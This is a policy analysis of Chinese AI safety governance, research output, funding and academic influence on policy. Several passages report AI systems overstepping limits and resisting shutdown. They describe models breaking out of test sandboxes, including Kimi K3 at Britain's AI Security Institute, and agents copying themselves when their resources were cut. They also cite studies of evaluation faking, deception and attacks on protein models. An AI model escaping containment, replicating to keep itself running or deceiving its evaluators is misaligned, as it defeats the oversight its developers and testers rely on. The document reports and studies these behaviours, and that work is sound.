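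Qing's proposals are much milder than the warning. Qing wants more research on detecting risks, tracing software flaws and spotting deepfakes, some room for industry to experiment, and computing power and training for poorer countries. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing suggests they start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing never proposes slowing AI development. Given these priorities, Qing probably doesn't expect an intelligence explosion within a few years.

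The timing is also suspicious, because the essay came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. But *Qiushi* publishes mainly for Party officials, and someone trying to impress Americans would not normally put the message in the middle of a long essay in Chinese.

### How analysts read the record

Sheehan and Singer see growing concern. In October 2025 they asked whether the framework was meant for foreigners, which might make it mostly diplomacy, or for Chinese officials and developers, which would make it more likely to reflect real views. They found signs of both but concluded that the main audience was domestic. TC260 issues an official English version, but it released the framework at China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. TC260 released the 2026 version at the same event, which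 fits their conclusion, although Guo was quoting it to foreign reporters the next day.

They write that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and they don't expect political content to stop being the leading concern among the risks. They suggest, more cautiously, that technical work may be giving substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk.

Channing Lee's division of the bureaucracy into "control" and "speed" offers another way to read the same texts. On this view, officials are mainly arguing about how much control to give up for faster growth, and the people who worry about frontier risks have little say. That would explain why the framework can call innovation its first task and still talk about human survival, since each camp got some of its own language included. It would also explain why loss of control attracted more attention once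 it involved hacking, which the control ministries already police. If Lee is right, one would expect the state to act on rogue agents that break into networks, and to do much less about training runs that might produce something dangerous later.

Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, thinks China has different worries. Chinese political leaders and the founders of its AI companies don't talk about superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence the way Altman once did. Chan attributes this partly to computing power. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have fewer chips and are progressing more slowly, so they think take-off is far away. Policymakers seem to agree, so neither group has much reason to slow down. Chan does see limited signs of change on cyberattacks and runaway AI.

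This reading explains Chen's essay very well but the framework's 2026 preface less well. Four days before Chan's article appeared, TC260 had written that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement. The *Qiushi* essay, two months later, also goes beyond what Chan described. But an official can accept that this process has begun and still think it has a long way to go. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, may have put Chan's point better when he told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

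The September 2025 issue of Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argued that the government had become cautious about hard law after its generative AI rules, and that the CAC was using TC260's annual updates to the framework as a substitute, to keep its influence in the meantime. If that is right, the updates show that the CAC wants to stay relevant, and are weaker evidence of how much anyone fears catastrophic risk.

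Part of that argument is out of date, because the CAC returned to binding rules in April 2026 with the measures on human-like chatbots. It was concerned enough about emotional dependence and minors to back those measures with fines. But the newsletter's description still holds for catastrophic risk. On models that deceive their evaluators, the CAC has so far only supervised a guidance document.

Growing concern still seems the best description of the record, if "concern" means attention. The texts have become more specific each year, and the warnings have moved up from a standards committee to the Party's journal. None of the other readings explains this change, though Lee and Geopolitechs better explain why so little has followed from it.

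### What would show that they mean it

Warnings are easy to make, particularly about other people's models. According to Chan, Wang cited the American break-outs as the example of extreme loss of control, and Chen named only American models. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, similarly got around the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to CNA. Reuters got no comment from Moonshot and mentions no reaction from the CAC. If a Chinese regulator had publicly asked Moonshot for an explanation, that would have been better evidence of Beijing's priorities than several essays. CAICT's coding tests are some evidence that the state takes the risk seriously, because CAICT published unflattering results about three leading Chinese developers.

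Spending would be more convincing than words, but there is little information about it. The *Qiushi* essay gives no figure for safety research. The research investment Chen asks for is in basic principles, chips, development frameworks and software, which would make Chinese AI stronger and less dependent on America. A budget for studying loss of control, published and repeated over several years, would be good evidence. So would a state testing centre with enough computing power to examine the largest models.

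The state's capacity to test AI is still incomplete, according to its own officials. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, told 央广网 that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. CAICT's safety benchmark covered power-seeking and hostility to humans when it began in April 2024, but a 2025 update that ChinAI examined reported only on hallucinations. CAICT didn't extend the benchmark to frontier risks until February 2026, which suggests that it didn't regard rogue AI as urgent.

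Binding duties are the clearest sign of how seriously the state takes a risk, because they require money from companies and effort from regulators. Chinese officials can turn guidance into rules quickly when they want to. Four months after the first framework, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within the year. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Nothing comparable has happened for dangerous-capability tests, which no binding rule yet requires.

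China's cabinet, the State Council, also has no explicit legal power to stop a dangerous project. In 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a "safety valve" that would let it suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. Zhou wanted this to follow a general AI law, but admitted that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether such a law is needed, according to Concordia AI.

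Enforcement has also focused on missing filings, banned content and training data rather than catastrophic risk. The state can hold companies back. In 2023 Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its generative AI measures, but the CAC was mostly worried about what the chatbots would say.

The best evidence may come from the mandatory national standard for AI agent safety that China has started drafting. Tse told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's 90-page report on agents, published in spring 2026, concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If the standard makes those limits compulsory, requires developers to show that an agent will stop when told to, and covers agents that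 a company uses only in its own laboratory, then Chinese officials will have accepted a real sacrifice to prevent loss of control. If it deals mainly with leaked data and banned content, Chan and Geopolitechs will look more persuasive than they do now.

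## What AI safety research do Chinese universities and state laboratories produce?

Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, according to a Concordia AI count reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities. Some of their work addresses the dangers that TC260 began describing in its guidance, such as models that copy themselves, deceive their testers or lose their safeguards after being released for anyone to download.

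### The main groups

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the closest thing the field has to a centre. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it a top producer of safety research, and CnAISDA uses the university's address and phone number. Several Tsinghua groups work on safety separately. Huang Minlie leads one that works on chatbots and large models, and another has studied how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V withstand attacks hidden in images.

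In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI also opened an AI safety hub. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, attended the launch and describes it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. One of the hub's five founding board members is a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua. Speakers said they wanted the hub to resemble Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where safety researchers from different organisations work side by side. Labenz searched for English-language coverage of the launch and found none.

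Yang Yaodong at Peking University works on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. One of his papers is about "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model corrects a stronger one. People may need a similar method if they ever have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The language-processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai has worked on removing knowledge from models, marking AI-generated text and testing whether agents use software tools safely.

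Zeng Yi leads much of the AI safety research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes his group's recent test suite, shows how hard it is to count Chinese institutions. Its title page lists five organisations, including the academy's BrainCog Lab and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Zeng belongs to all five. Of the 21 authors, 20 list the Beijing institute and 18 list BrainCog. Because these are mostly the same people, counting the organisations would make the collaboration look broader than it is.

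The Beijing institute is also easy to confuse with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory that trains its own models and brings researchers together. In March 2025, the United States added BAAI to its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Scientists are still allowed to talk to BAAI, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage them because it is unclear when a technical conversation counts as a technology transfer.

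Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, is the largest contributor identified in the available figures. ChinaTalk says it accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, which would be five or six a month at the April 2026 rate. The lab also builds the InternLM family of models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is known for the "45-degree" principle, introduced in 2024, which holds that a model's safety and capability should rise together, along the diagonal of a graph that plots one against the other. Labenz places today's Chinese models below that line and says Chinese researchers don't much dispute it.

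### What the paper count measures

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the six months to May 2024, up from six a month over the previous seven months. The count was about 36 in June 2025. The April 2026 figure of 57 is almost four times the 2024 average, although this compares a single month with a six-month average. Labenz says output grew more than tenfold, from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 in mid-2026. The growth was closer to ninefold based on Concordia AI's 2024 figures.

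For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI counted only papers and preprints that studied frontier models and had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. Frontier models mostly meant large general-purpose models but included AI built for scientific research. Concordia AI then sorted the papers by subject, such as alignment, resistance to attack, or tests for dangerous abilities.

These criteria especially undercount research on how models work internally, which often uses small models because they are easier to analyze. Concordia AI also excludes military AI and most "security" work, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, so a Chinese official asked for the number of papers on AI *anquan* could truthfully give a much larger figure. The count also omits unpublished work inside companies and government laboratories.

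The label "Chinese" is also loose, since one of the 11 key research groups in the 2024 report is at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. To identify these groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three people listed on each paper, who usually guided the work. A group qualified if one of these people had guided at least three papers in about a year. The list had shrunk from 13 groups to 11 since the previous October, even though the number of papers had more than doubled, because Concordia AI had made its criteria stricter.

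The count does not measure quality, which Concordia AI tried to estimate from the careers of the groups' leaders. It found that eight of the 11 groups had a leader who had won or been nominated for a major conference award, or who was among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia AI admits that these measures are incomplete and out of date. They also include work on any subject, so an eminent computer vision specialist would score well even with only one safety paper.

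There is no good American figure for comparison. Labenz used AI chatbots to get an estimate of between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month for the United States, or perhaps the English-speaking world. That estimate is too rough to show who leads, since China would have already caught up at the low end and be several times behind at the high end.

### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It uses red lines to mark dangers that developers should not accept and yellow lines to mark the point at which a model is getting close to them. The laboratory had explained the idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024), as an addition to the responsible scaling policies of companies such as Anthropic. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, but once it crosses that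 line the developer must provide stronger evidence of safety and stronger protection.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the framework's biological red line as an example. A model crosses it by "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The prescribed tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. The framework is voluntary, so crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release only if the developer has adopted it.

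The laboratory then applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which reports tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research and development, meaning AI that improves AI without adequate human supervision. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds.

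The laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted how similar the laboratory's methods and the risks it tested for were to those in American and British testing. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese testers had previously paid little attention to models that deceive strategically or could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

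A finding that a model has not crossed a red line is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Someone who answers multiple-choice questions about pathogens well may still be unable to carry out experiments, and a model may have abilities that its testers did not think to test. The laboratory warned that limits in its methods might affect the accuracy of its results.

The cyber result also seems inconsistent with CAICT's poor ratings for Chinese coding models four months later, probably because the two evaluations measured different things. CAICT mainly found weak safeguards, according to Concordia AI's summary. A model can lack the capability to cross the yellow line for cyberattacks and still give working attack code to anyone who asks.

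The July 2025 results also do not describe the models of late 2026. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI announced in August 2026 that risk scores on its separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI has since worked on a framework for open-weight models with Z.AI, a company spun out of Tsinghua. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set it out in November in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

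### Would a model copy itself unasked?

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan declared in a paper's title that frontier AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". Labenz treats the paper as an early counterpart to Western work on the same danger, but sceptics objected that copying itself on request, in a setting built for the purpose, does not show that a model would try to escape.

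Shanghai AI Laboratory later studied behaviour closer to the sceptics' concern. For a 2025 paper on the "agent matrix", summarised by AI Safety in China, it gave agents a plausible reason to replicate and observed what they did. In one scenario, the load on a computer system rose suddenly while an agent was monitoring it, and extra copies could have helped the agent keep up. In the other, the resources the agent needed to keep running were cut.

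The researchers divided self-replication into four stages. An agent had to recognise that the situation called for action, form an intention to replicate, succeed in making a copy, and check that the copy had served its purpose. Unlike a single pass or fail, these stages distinguish models that intend to copy themselves but can't from models that can but don't try. More than half of the 21 models tended towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

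When traffic surges, a competent engineer might well start more copies of a program, so the result of the first scenario depends on where the researchers drew the line between sensible and excessive copying. The second scenario is more worrying, because an agent that copies itself when its resources are cut is resisting a decision about its own operation. But both scenarios were staged, and neither shows that an agent could escape a well-guarded system.

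### Training protein models to avoid toxins

Most alignment training is done on chatbots, but some Chinese groups have applied it to AI models that design proteins. These models can help develop medicines, but the worry is that they could also design toxins or parts of viruses.

A team from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton built SafeProtein, a set of tests of whether protein models can be made to produce harmful sequences. They collected 429 toxins and viral proteins that earlier experiments had confirmed as harmful, then tried to get two widely used models, ESM3 and DPLM2, to regenerate them. AI Safety in China reports that, in the best result for an attacker, 70% of attempts succeeded despite safety filters. Someone would still have to make the protein to turn a harmful sequence into a working toxin.

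A Zhejiang University paper proposes preference training as a possible remedy. With a chatbot, this usually means showing the model pairs of answers and training it to favour the better one. This is harder with proteins because a person can't tell by looking which of two sequences is dangerous, so the researchers built a database that links harmful proteins to safe ones through their biological properties. They then used it to train the model to avoid the harmful ones.

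The trained models produced fewer dangerous proteins and remained useful. This is promising, but the researchers tested the method on ProtGPT2, Progen2 and InstructProtein, not on the two models in which SafeProtein's attacks had exposed a serious weakness.

### Unlearning, for models that anyone can download

Chinese researchers were working on the problem of removable safeguards in open-weight models before TC260 warned about it in 2026. If a model has only learned to refuse dangerous questions, someone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing. "Unlearning" is an attempt to remove the dangerous knowledge itself.

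Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities published one such method in 2025, arguing that earlier methods only suppress unwanted information. A common earlier method trains the model to do badly on the dangerous material, but the information may remain in the model, where further training can recover it.

Their alternative changes the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it computes on the way from a question to an answer. It applies a projection, an operation much like casting a shadow. A shadow on the ground shows how long and wide an object is but not how tall, and you can't work out the height from the shadow alone. In the simplest case, if a direction *v* of length one carries the unwanted information, the projection replaces each hidden state *h* with

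*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The part of *h* that pointed along *v* is gone, and no later calculation can recover it from what remains.

The team tested the method by making models forget whole school subjects from ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. The method did better than the alternatives on both, and the researchers say that even retraining doesn't bring the information back. The mathematics shows only that the information is lost at that point in the model. A determined user could try to teach the material again, and the model might store it in some other direction. Only experiments can show whether this works, and an attacker may try harder than the researchers did.

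A team at South China University of Technology took a different approach to the same problem, making the attack itself damage the model. They trained the model to answer harmful questions with something harmless and irrelevant, so that a request for bomb-making instructions might get a recipe for coffee. If an attacker then retrains the model to be harmful, the model loses its general ability to follow instructions and becomes useless to the attacker. The method beat other defences on several benchmarks.

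Either method would be valuable to Chinese companies, which release many of their best models with open weights. But it would protect only the models whose developers use it, and an attacker can download a different one.

### Robots, and other work from 2026

In November 2025 a Chinese group showed that slightly altered data could make robots' AI systems fail. These systems combine vision, language and physical action, so a failure could make a robot arm move the wrong way.

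Five months later the group published STRONG-VLA, a defence that trains a model first to withstand altered data and then to do its task. Learning the task could undo the resistance, but Labenz reports that it mostly held. He adds that, like comparable American defences, STRONG-VLA doesn't always work.

Other papers from 2026 study the internal workings of models. One from March is motivated by the concern that a model can comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned, which could lead to rare but serious failures. Concordia AI's criticism in the 2024 report, that China produced little work of this kind, may no longer hold.

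At an event around the World AI Conference in July, Labenz also saw researchers present a way to confine hazardous abilities to particular parts of a model, which the developer could switch off or remove. For example, a company could release a model without the parts that encode how to engineer a pandemic. He has found no written version of the work, and without one outsiders cannot check how well the method works.

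### How similar is it to Western research?

Labenz thinks that nearly every Chinese paper he looked at has a Western counterpart. The table gives some of his examples.

| Danger or approach | Chinese work | Western work he compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Models that copy themselves | Fudan's 2024 paper | Palisade Research |
| Models that behave differently when someone is testing them | A 2025 paper on "evaluation faking" | Anthropic |
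| Models that deceive | DeceptionBench, 2025 | Apollo Research |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | A 2025 paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory | The "Guaranteed Safe AI" programme, which the paper cites |
| Confining dangerous abilities to removable parts | The method presented in July 2026 | AE Studio, with Anthropic |

Much of the resemblance is deliberate. At the Tsinghua launch, speakers showed the logos of Apollo, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute on their slides and credited those organizations' earlier work as inspiration. But Labenz set out to rebut the claim that China doesn't care about safety, and he chose papers partly because their titles sounded familiar. He says he hasn't studied one of them and can't judge it. His comparison shows that researchers in the two countries are studying the same questions, but it doesn't establish whether their work is equally good.

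Robots get more attention in Chinese safety research. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests for harmony, described as a Chinese value, alongside the usual standards of harmlessness. Chinese researchers also prefer to make models follow clear rules reliably, whereas some Americans hope to give a model a good character of its own. Labenz repeatedly asked whether anyone was trying to base a model's values on Confucian thought but found nobody. One professor told him that they were all engineers and had never really studied philosophy.

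Chinese and American safety researchers differ more in their professional cultures than in their papers. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on safety whether colleagues shared estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe over lunch. The professor said they didn't and asked whether Americans really did. He also called *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about a race to superintelligence, "too political". So someone who looks for long Chinese essays about AI catastrophe will find few and may wrongly conclude that no one in China is working on the technical problems.

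AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that China's safety field was "far less mature" than America's in both technical work and policy. That may be less true now, since the number of Chinese safety papers published each month has risen by more than 50% since June 2025. But a field's maturity also depends on whether researchers can spend years on a problem, and few researchers in China can do that.

### Who pays for it?

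ChinaTalk argued in October 2026 that the main obstacle to Chinese AI safety research is a lack of money, not ideology. Independent research has almost no funding. Graduates who worry about AI risk can join an underfunded doctoral programme or compete for a few posts, but most have to take another job and work on safety in their spare time.

China has many rich people, but its charities receive far less money than American ones. ChinaTalk cites Forbes figures of 539 Chinese billionaires worth a total of $2.2 trillion and 989 American billionaires worth $8.4 trillion, about four times as much. In 2023, American charities received $557 billion in donations, about 27 times the roughly $21 billion that Chinese charities received.

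The law accounts for part of the difference. China's Charity Law of 2016 gave charities a clearer legal status and tax incentives, but requires them to work under the Party's leadership. The government wanted private money for causes it had already approved, not for organisations with their own agendas. Companies provide 77% of donations in China, while individuals provide 67% in the United States. Most Chinese donations go to health and education, and about a tenth goes to scientific research. Scandals have also made many people suspicious of charities.

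In the West, by contrast, a few people with an unusual worry about AI could persuade one wealthy donor to fund them, then work on the problem for years before any government took an interest. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors now give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety.

These donors can't simply send money to Beijing, because another 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under police supervision. Before the law, many Chinese non-profits got 80–90% of their funding from abroad, but within a few years they were getting about that share from inside China.

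The main state institutions in this field are Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, CAICT and TC260, and each has other work that competes with safety for staff and money. ChinaTalk's complaint is partly that researchers who depend on the state have less freedom to choose what they work on. They usually need a senior person to approve of an idea first, while researchers in a small American non-profit can pursue one that no official or company thinks important.

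The funding probably also influences what researchers write. Doctoral students need publications, and a new benchmark or chatbot attack can become a paper within months. A ten-year project that may fail is harder to justify to a university. This would help explain why so many of the Chinese papers cover tests and defences for existing models, although plenty of Western papers do too.

ChinaTalk's evidence on funding is weaker than its account of the law. EconoTimes points out that national donation figures don't show how much reaches safety researchers, and the figures also exclude university salaries and state grants. The Tsinghua hub is also a partial exception, because its organisers told Labenz that the money came from neither the government nor the university, and he guessed that it was philanthropic. A donor can apparently support safety research in China if a prestigious university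 is willing to host it. ChinaTalk is therefore more persuasive about independent organisations than about the whole field.

### Do Western policymakers underrate this work?

The self-replication and protein papers show that Chinese researchers care about more than protecting the Party, contrary to what the commentators Samm Sacks describes say of China. None of this work helps with censorship, and much of it would be useful to American laboratories now.

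Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds it plausible that some Chinese experts comment or publish on AI safety largely to gain a place among the world's farsighted scientists. Western academics like recognition too, and whether an unlearning method works doesn't depend on its inventors' motives. Motives matter more when an expert signs a statement than when a team publishes results that others can test.

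People can also overrate the research, and those who admire the rising paper count are the most likely to do so. A paper from Peking University makes a Hangzhou company's chatbot safer only if the company adopts its method. Even Labenz, a sympathetic observer, says that Chinese models still have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. The papers also don't show what China's leadership would give up for safety. Most come from academics who have no power over a company's training runs, and the state funds only part of the work as a deliberate policy.

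Underrating the research is probably a worse mistake for American officials than overrating it. Overrating it might make them somewhat too optimistic in negotiations, which inspections or tests could correct. But if they assume there is nothing to read, they will miss defences for the Chinese open-weight models that Americans already download, and they won't know whom to call when one of those models does something alarming.

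## How much do Chinese academics shape policy?

Some of the professors who publish on AI safety also advise ministries, sit on standards committees or draft model laws. They have had more success with individual provisions in narrow rules than with large proposals. Scholars have been drafting AI laws for three years, but this has not yet led the government to publish its own AI bill.

### From a sociology paper to Article 20

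Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers. The first is a change in the world, such as a new technology or a scandal. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine whether it counts as a problem and which solutions are acceptable. In the third layer, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about what to do. Finally, the Party and state bureaucracies turn some of those ideas into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

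Article 20 of the 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms went through all four. It tells platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, which looks out of place in a regulation mostly about news feeds. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, worked out how it got there:

1. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and other sociologists spent years surveying food delivery drivers, whose routes, deadlines and pay depended on algorithms. They drew on American research, including the anthropologist Nick Seaver's idea of "algorithms as culture".
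2. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their work in a long exposé. It described drivers running red lights to meet the deadlines of Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98% of the market.
3. The article went viral and state media joined in the criticism. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" for delivery times.
4. A month later the CAC included protections for such workers in its draft provisions, and they survived into the final text.

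Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry were the reason for the clause. An engineering manager at one of the platforms said that changing the algorithm became a top priority. Meituan now calculates four delivery times and uses the longest, according to its entry in the algorithm registry. It's less clear that drivers are better off, and Sheehan mentions anecdotal evidence that the work is still gruelling.

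The sociologists were also lucky with their timing. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, think the exposé might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier, when the government was championing technology companies. By late 2020 the government was turning against them, and it later fined Meituan $530 million in an antitrust case. Sun could write that the delivery algorithms mainly reflected "the logic of capitalism", but police detained drivers who tried to organise strikes over the same conditions.

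Academics also influence policy more directly. The CAC knows how to control online content but has limited legal and technical expertise in AI, so it may consult more than a hundred outside experts on one regulation. Most only comment, but some write parts of the text. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, to other ministries, to the public, and back to the ministries. Each bureau has its own circle of experts, and the CAC doesn't always publish their names, so foreigners often can't tell whose advice affected the regulation.

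Companies compete with professors to influence policy. In 2020 Tencent's in-house think tank proposed the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfake", and two years later the CAC used it in the title of a regulation. This may have backfired on Tencent, because the CAC also adopted a broad definition that covered far more than face swaps.

Sheehan starts from a finished regulation and traces its parts back to their origins. This is a good way to find ideas that succeeded, but it misses those that never reached the final text. His cases show that scholars can shape a rule, but they are little evidence of how often scholars do.

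### CnAISDA

Academics largely built the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) themselves. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its origins, drawing on dozens of interviews. Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Several groups seem to have competed for the role during 2024. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent the Chinese institute.

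The result was a network of institutions, so the government did not have to choose just one. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is under the industry ministry, like CAICT, but had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that its role may be to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development.

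The people behind CnAISDA are better known than the organisation. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, isn't listed on CnAISDA's website but became its public champion.

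They launched it in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The launch document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for international cooperation. It set no requirements for Chinese developers.

Fu said that CnAISDA had government support, but didn't say which part of the government supported it or what the support was for. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget at CnAISDA, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. Several of its members test models, but CnAISDA itself does not.

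CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), this was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Huo Fupeng of the NDRC told the audience that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", the first public confirmation by an official. An updated set of voluntary company commitments was also released at the session, with 22 signatories, up from 17. Huo described government support rather than a mandate, and he did not announce any power for CnAISDA to test models or demand anything from developers.

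In September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The body now exists, and *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Li, 2026) describes it as an intergovernmental organisation with a permanent headquarters in Shanghai. It has diplomatic standing that CnAISDA lacks, so it may well replace CnAISDA in negotiations between governments. CnAISDA could remain useful for scientists who want to compare test methods, since the new body is a less obvious place to do so.

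Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA a significant victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risk. They also think the government backed it mostly to take part in international discussions. Both are plausible, since the academics were offering Beijing a way into those discussions that required almost nothing of it. A more demanding proposal has had less success. In the month CnAISDA launched in Paris, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argued in a journal run by People's Daily for an institution to coordinate safety work between government, industry and researchers. He mentioned the American institute as a possible model, according to AI Safety in China. Nothing public suggests that CnAISDA has been given that role within China.

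### Access to the leadership and to standards

On 25 April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, was the guest lecturer at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. He is an expert in computer vision and computing architecture who had rarely discussed large models in public. He had been a delegate to three Party congresses. Xi told the session that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the Chinese government had not used about AI before.

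Three months later, Zheng told the World AI Conference that once AI controlled its own training, it could develop beyond what people can predict or control. This warning took up a single slide. The published account of the Politburo session covers Xi's speech but not Zheng's lecture, so it doesn't show whether Zheng gave the Politburo the same warning. Xi's speech was presumably written before the session, so it is not good evidence that Zheng persuaded him.

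Singer and colleagues saw the session as a sign that the group behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership. That seems optimistic, because the Politburo could have invited Yao or Xue, who had both warned publicly about extreme risks, but heard from a computer vision specialist instead.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has less glamorous access that may matter more. Since March 2026 he has chaired WG9, TC260's working group on AI safety, which gives him a say in the standards that companies use to prepare their filings. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results, according to AI Safety in China.

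His four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Days after the meeting, TC260 published its AI priorities for 2026:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- human-like chatbots
- agents
- guardrails
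- data security and personal information

Catastrophic risk is not a separate item on the group's agenda, though standards on agents and guardrails could cover some of it. Zhou, who chairs the group, is known for proposing red lines for frontier models, but the agenda so far is fairly conventional. It is too early to say how much he can change it.

### The draft laws

Legal scholars have tried to shape policy by drafting AI laws themselves. Zhou Hui's group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023 and revised it in 2024 and 2025. The third version kept a licensing system for high-risk uses and added protection for whistleblowers, an idea also under discussion in California. In spring 2026 the group outlined a fourth version, which would require developers to guard against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at China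 University of Political Science and Law published their own draft in 2024, and the two groups increasingly share authors and ideas. A Zhejiang University draft followed in October 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

The state has moved more slowly. Geopolitechs' *China’s AI law recent developments* (2025) reports that Zhang Linghan, one of the country's best-known scholars of AI law, pointed out in the newspaper Legal Daily that the State Council had dropped the AI law from its legislative plan in 2025. Officials have since become more supportive. In May 2026, a vice minister of justice promised to speed up "comprehensive legislative work" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026). That November, the NDRC also promised faster legislation, including building the "four beams and eight pillars" (a Chinese idiom for a main framework)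 of an AI legal system. But Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* finds no official draft.

Even if China passes a law that resembles the scholars' drafts, it will be hard to tell who influenced whom. The outline of the fourth CASS draft repeats the Politburo session's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so on that point the scholars were probably following the leadership.

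State media also quote scholars in support of policy. In People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, Zhou Hui explains why AI needs a sound legal framework, and another law professor praises the existing rules. Foreign readers can use such articles to see which experts the Party is happy to quote, but not to tell whether it listens to them.

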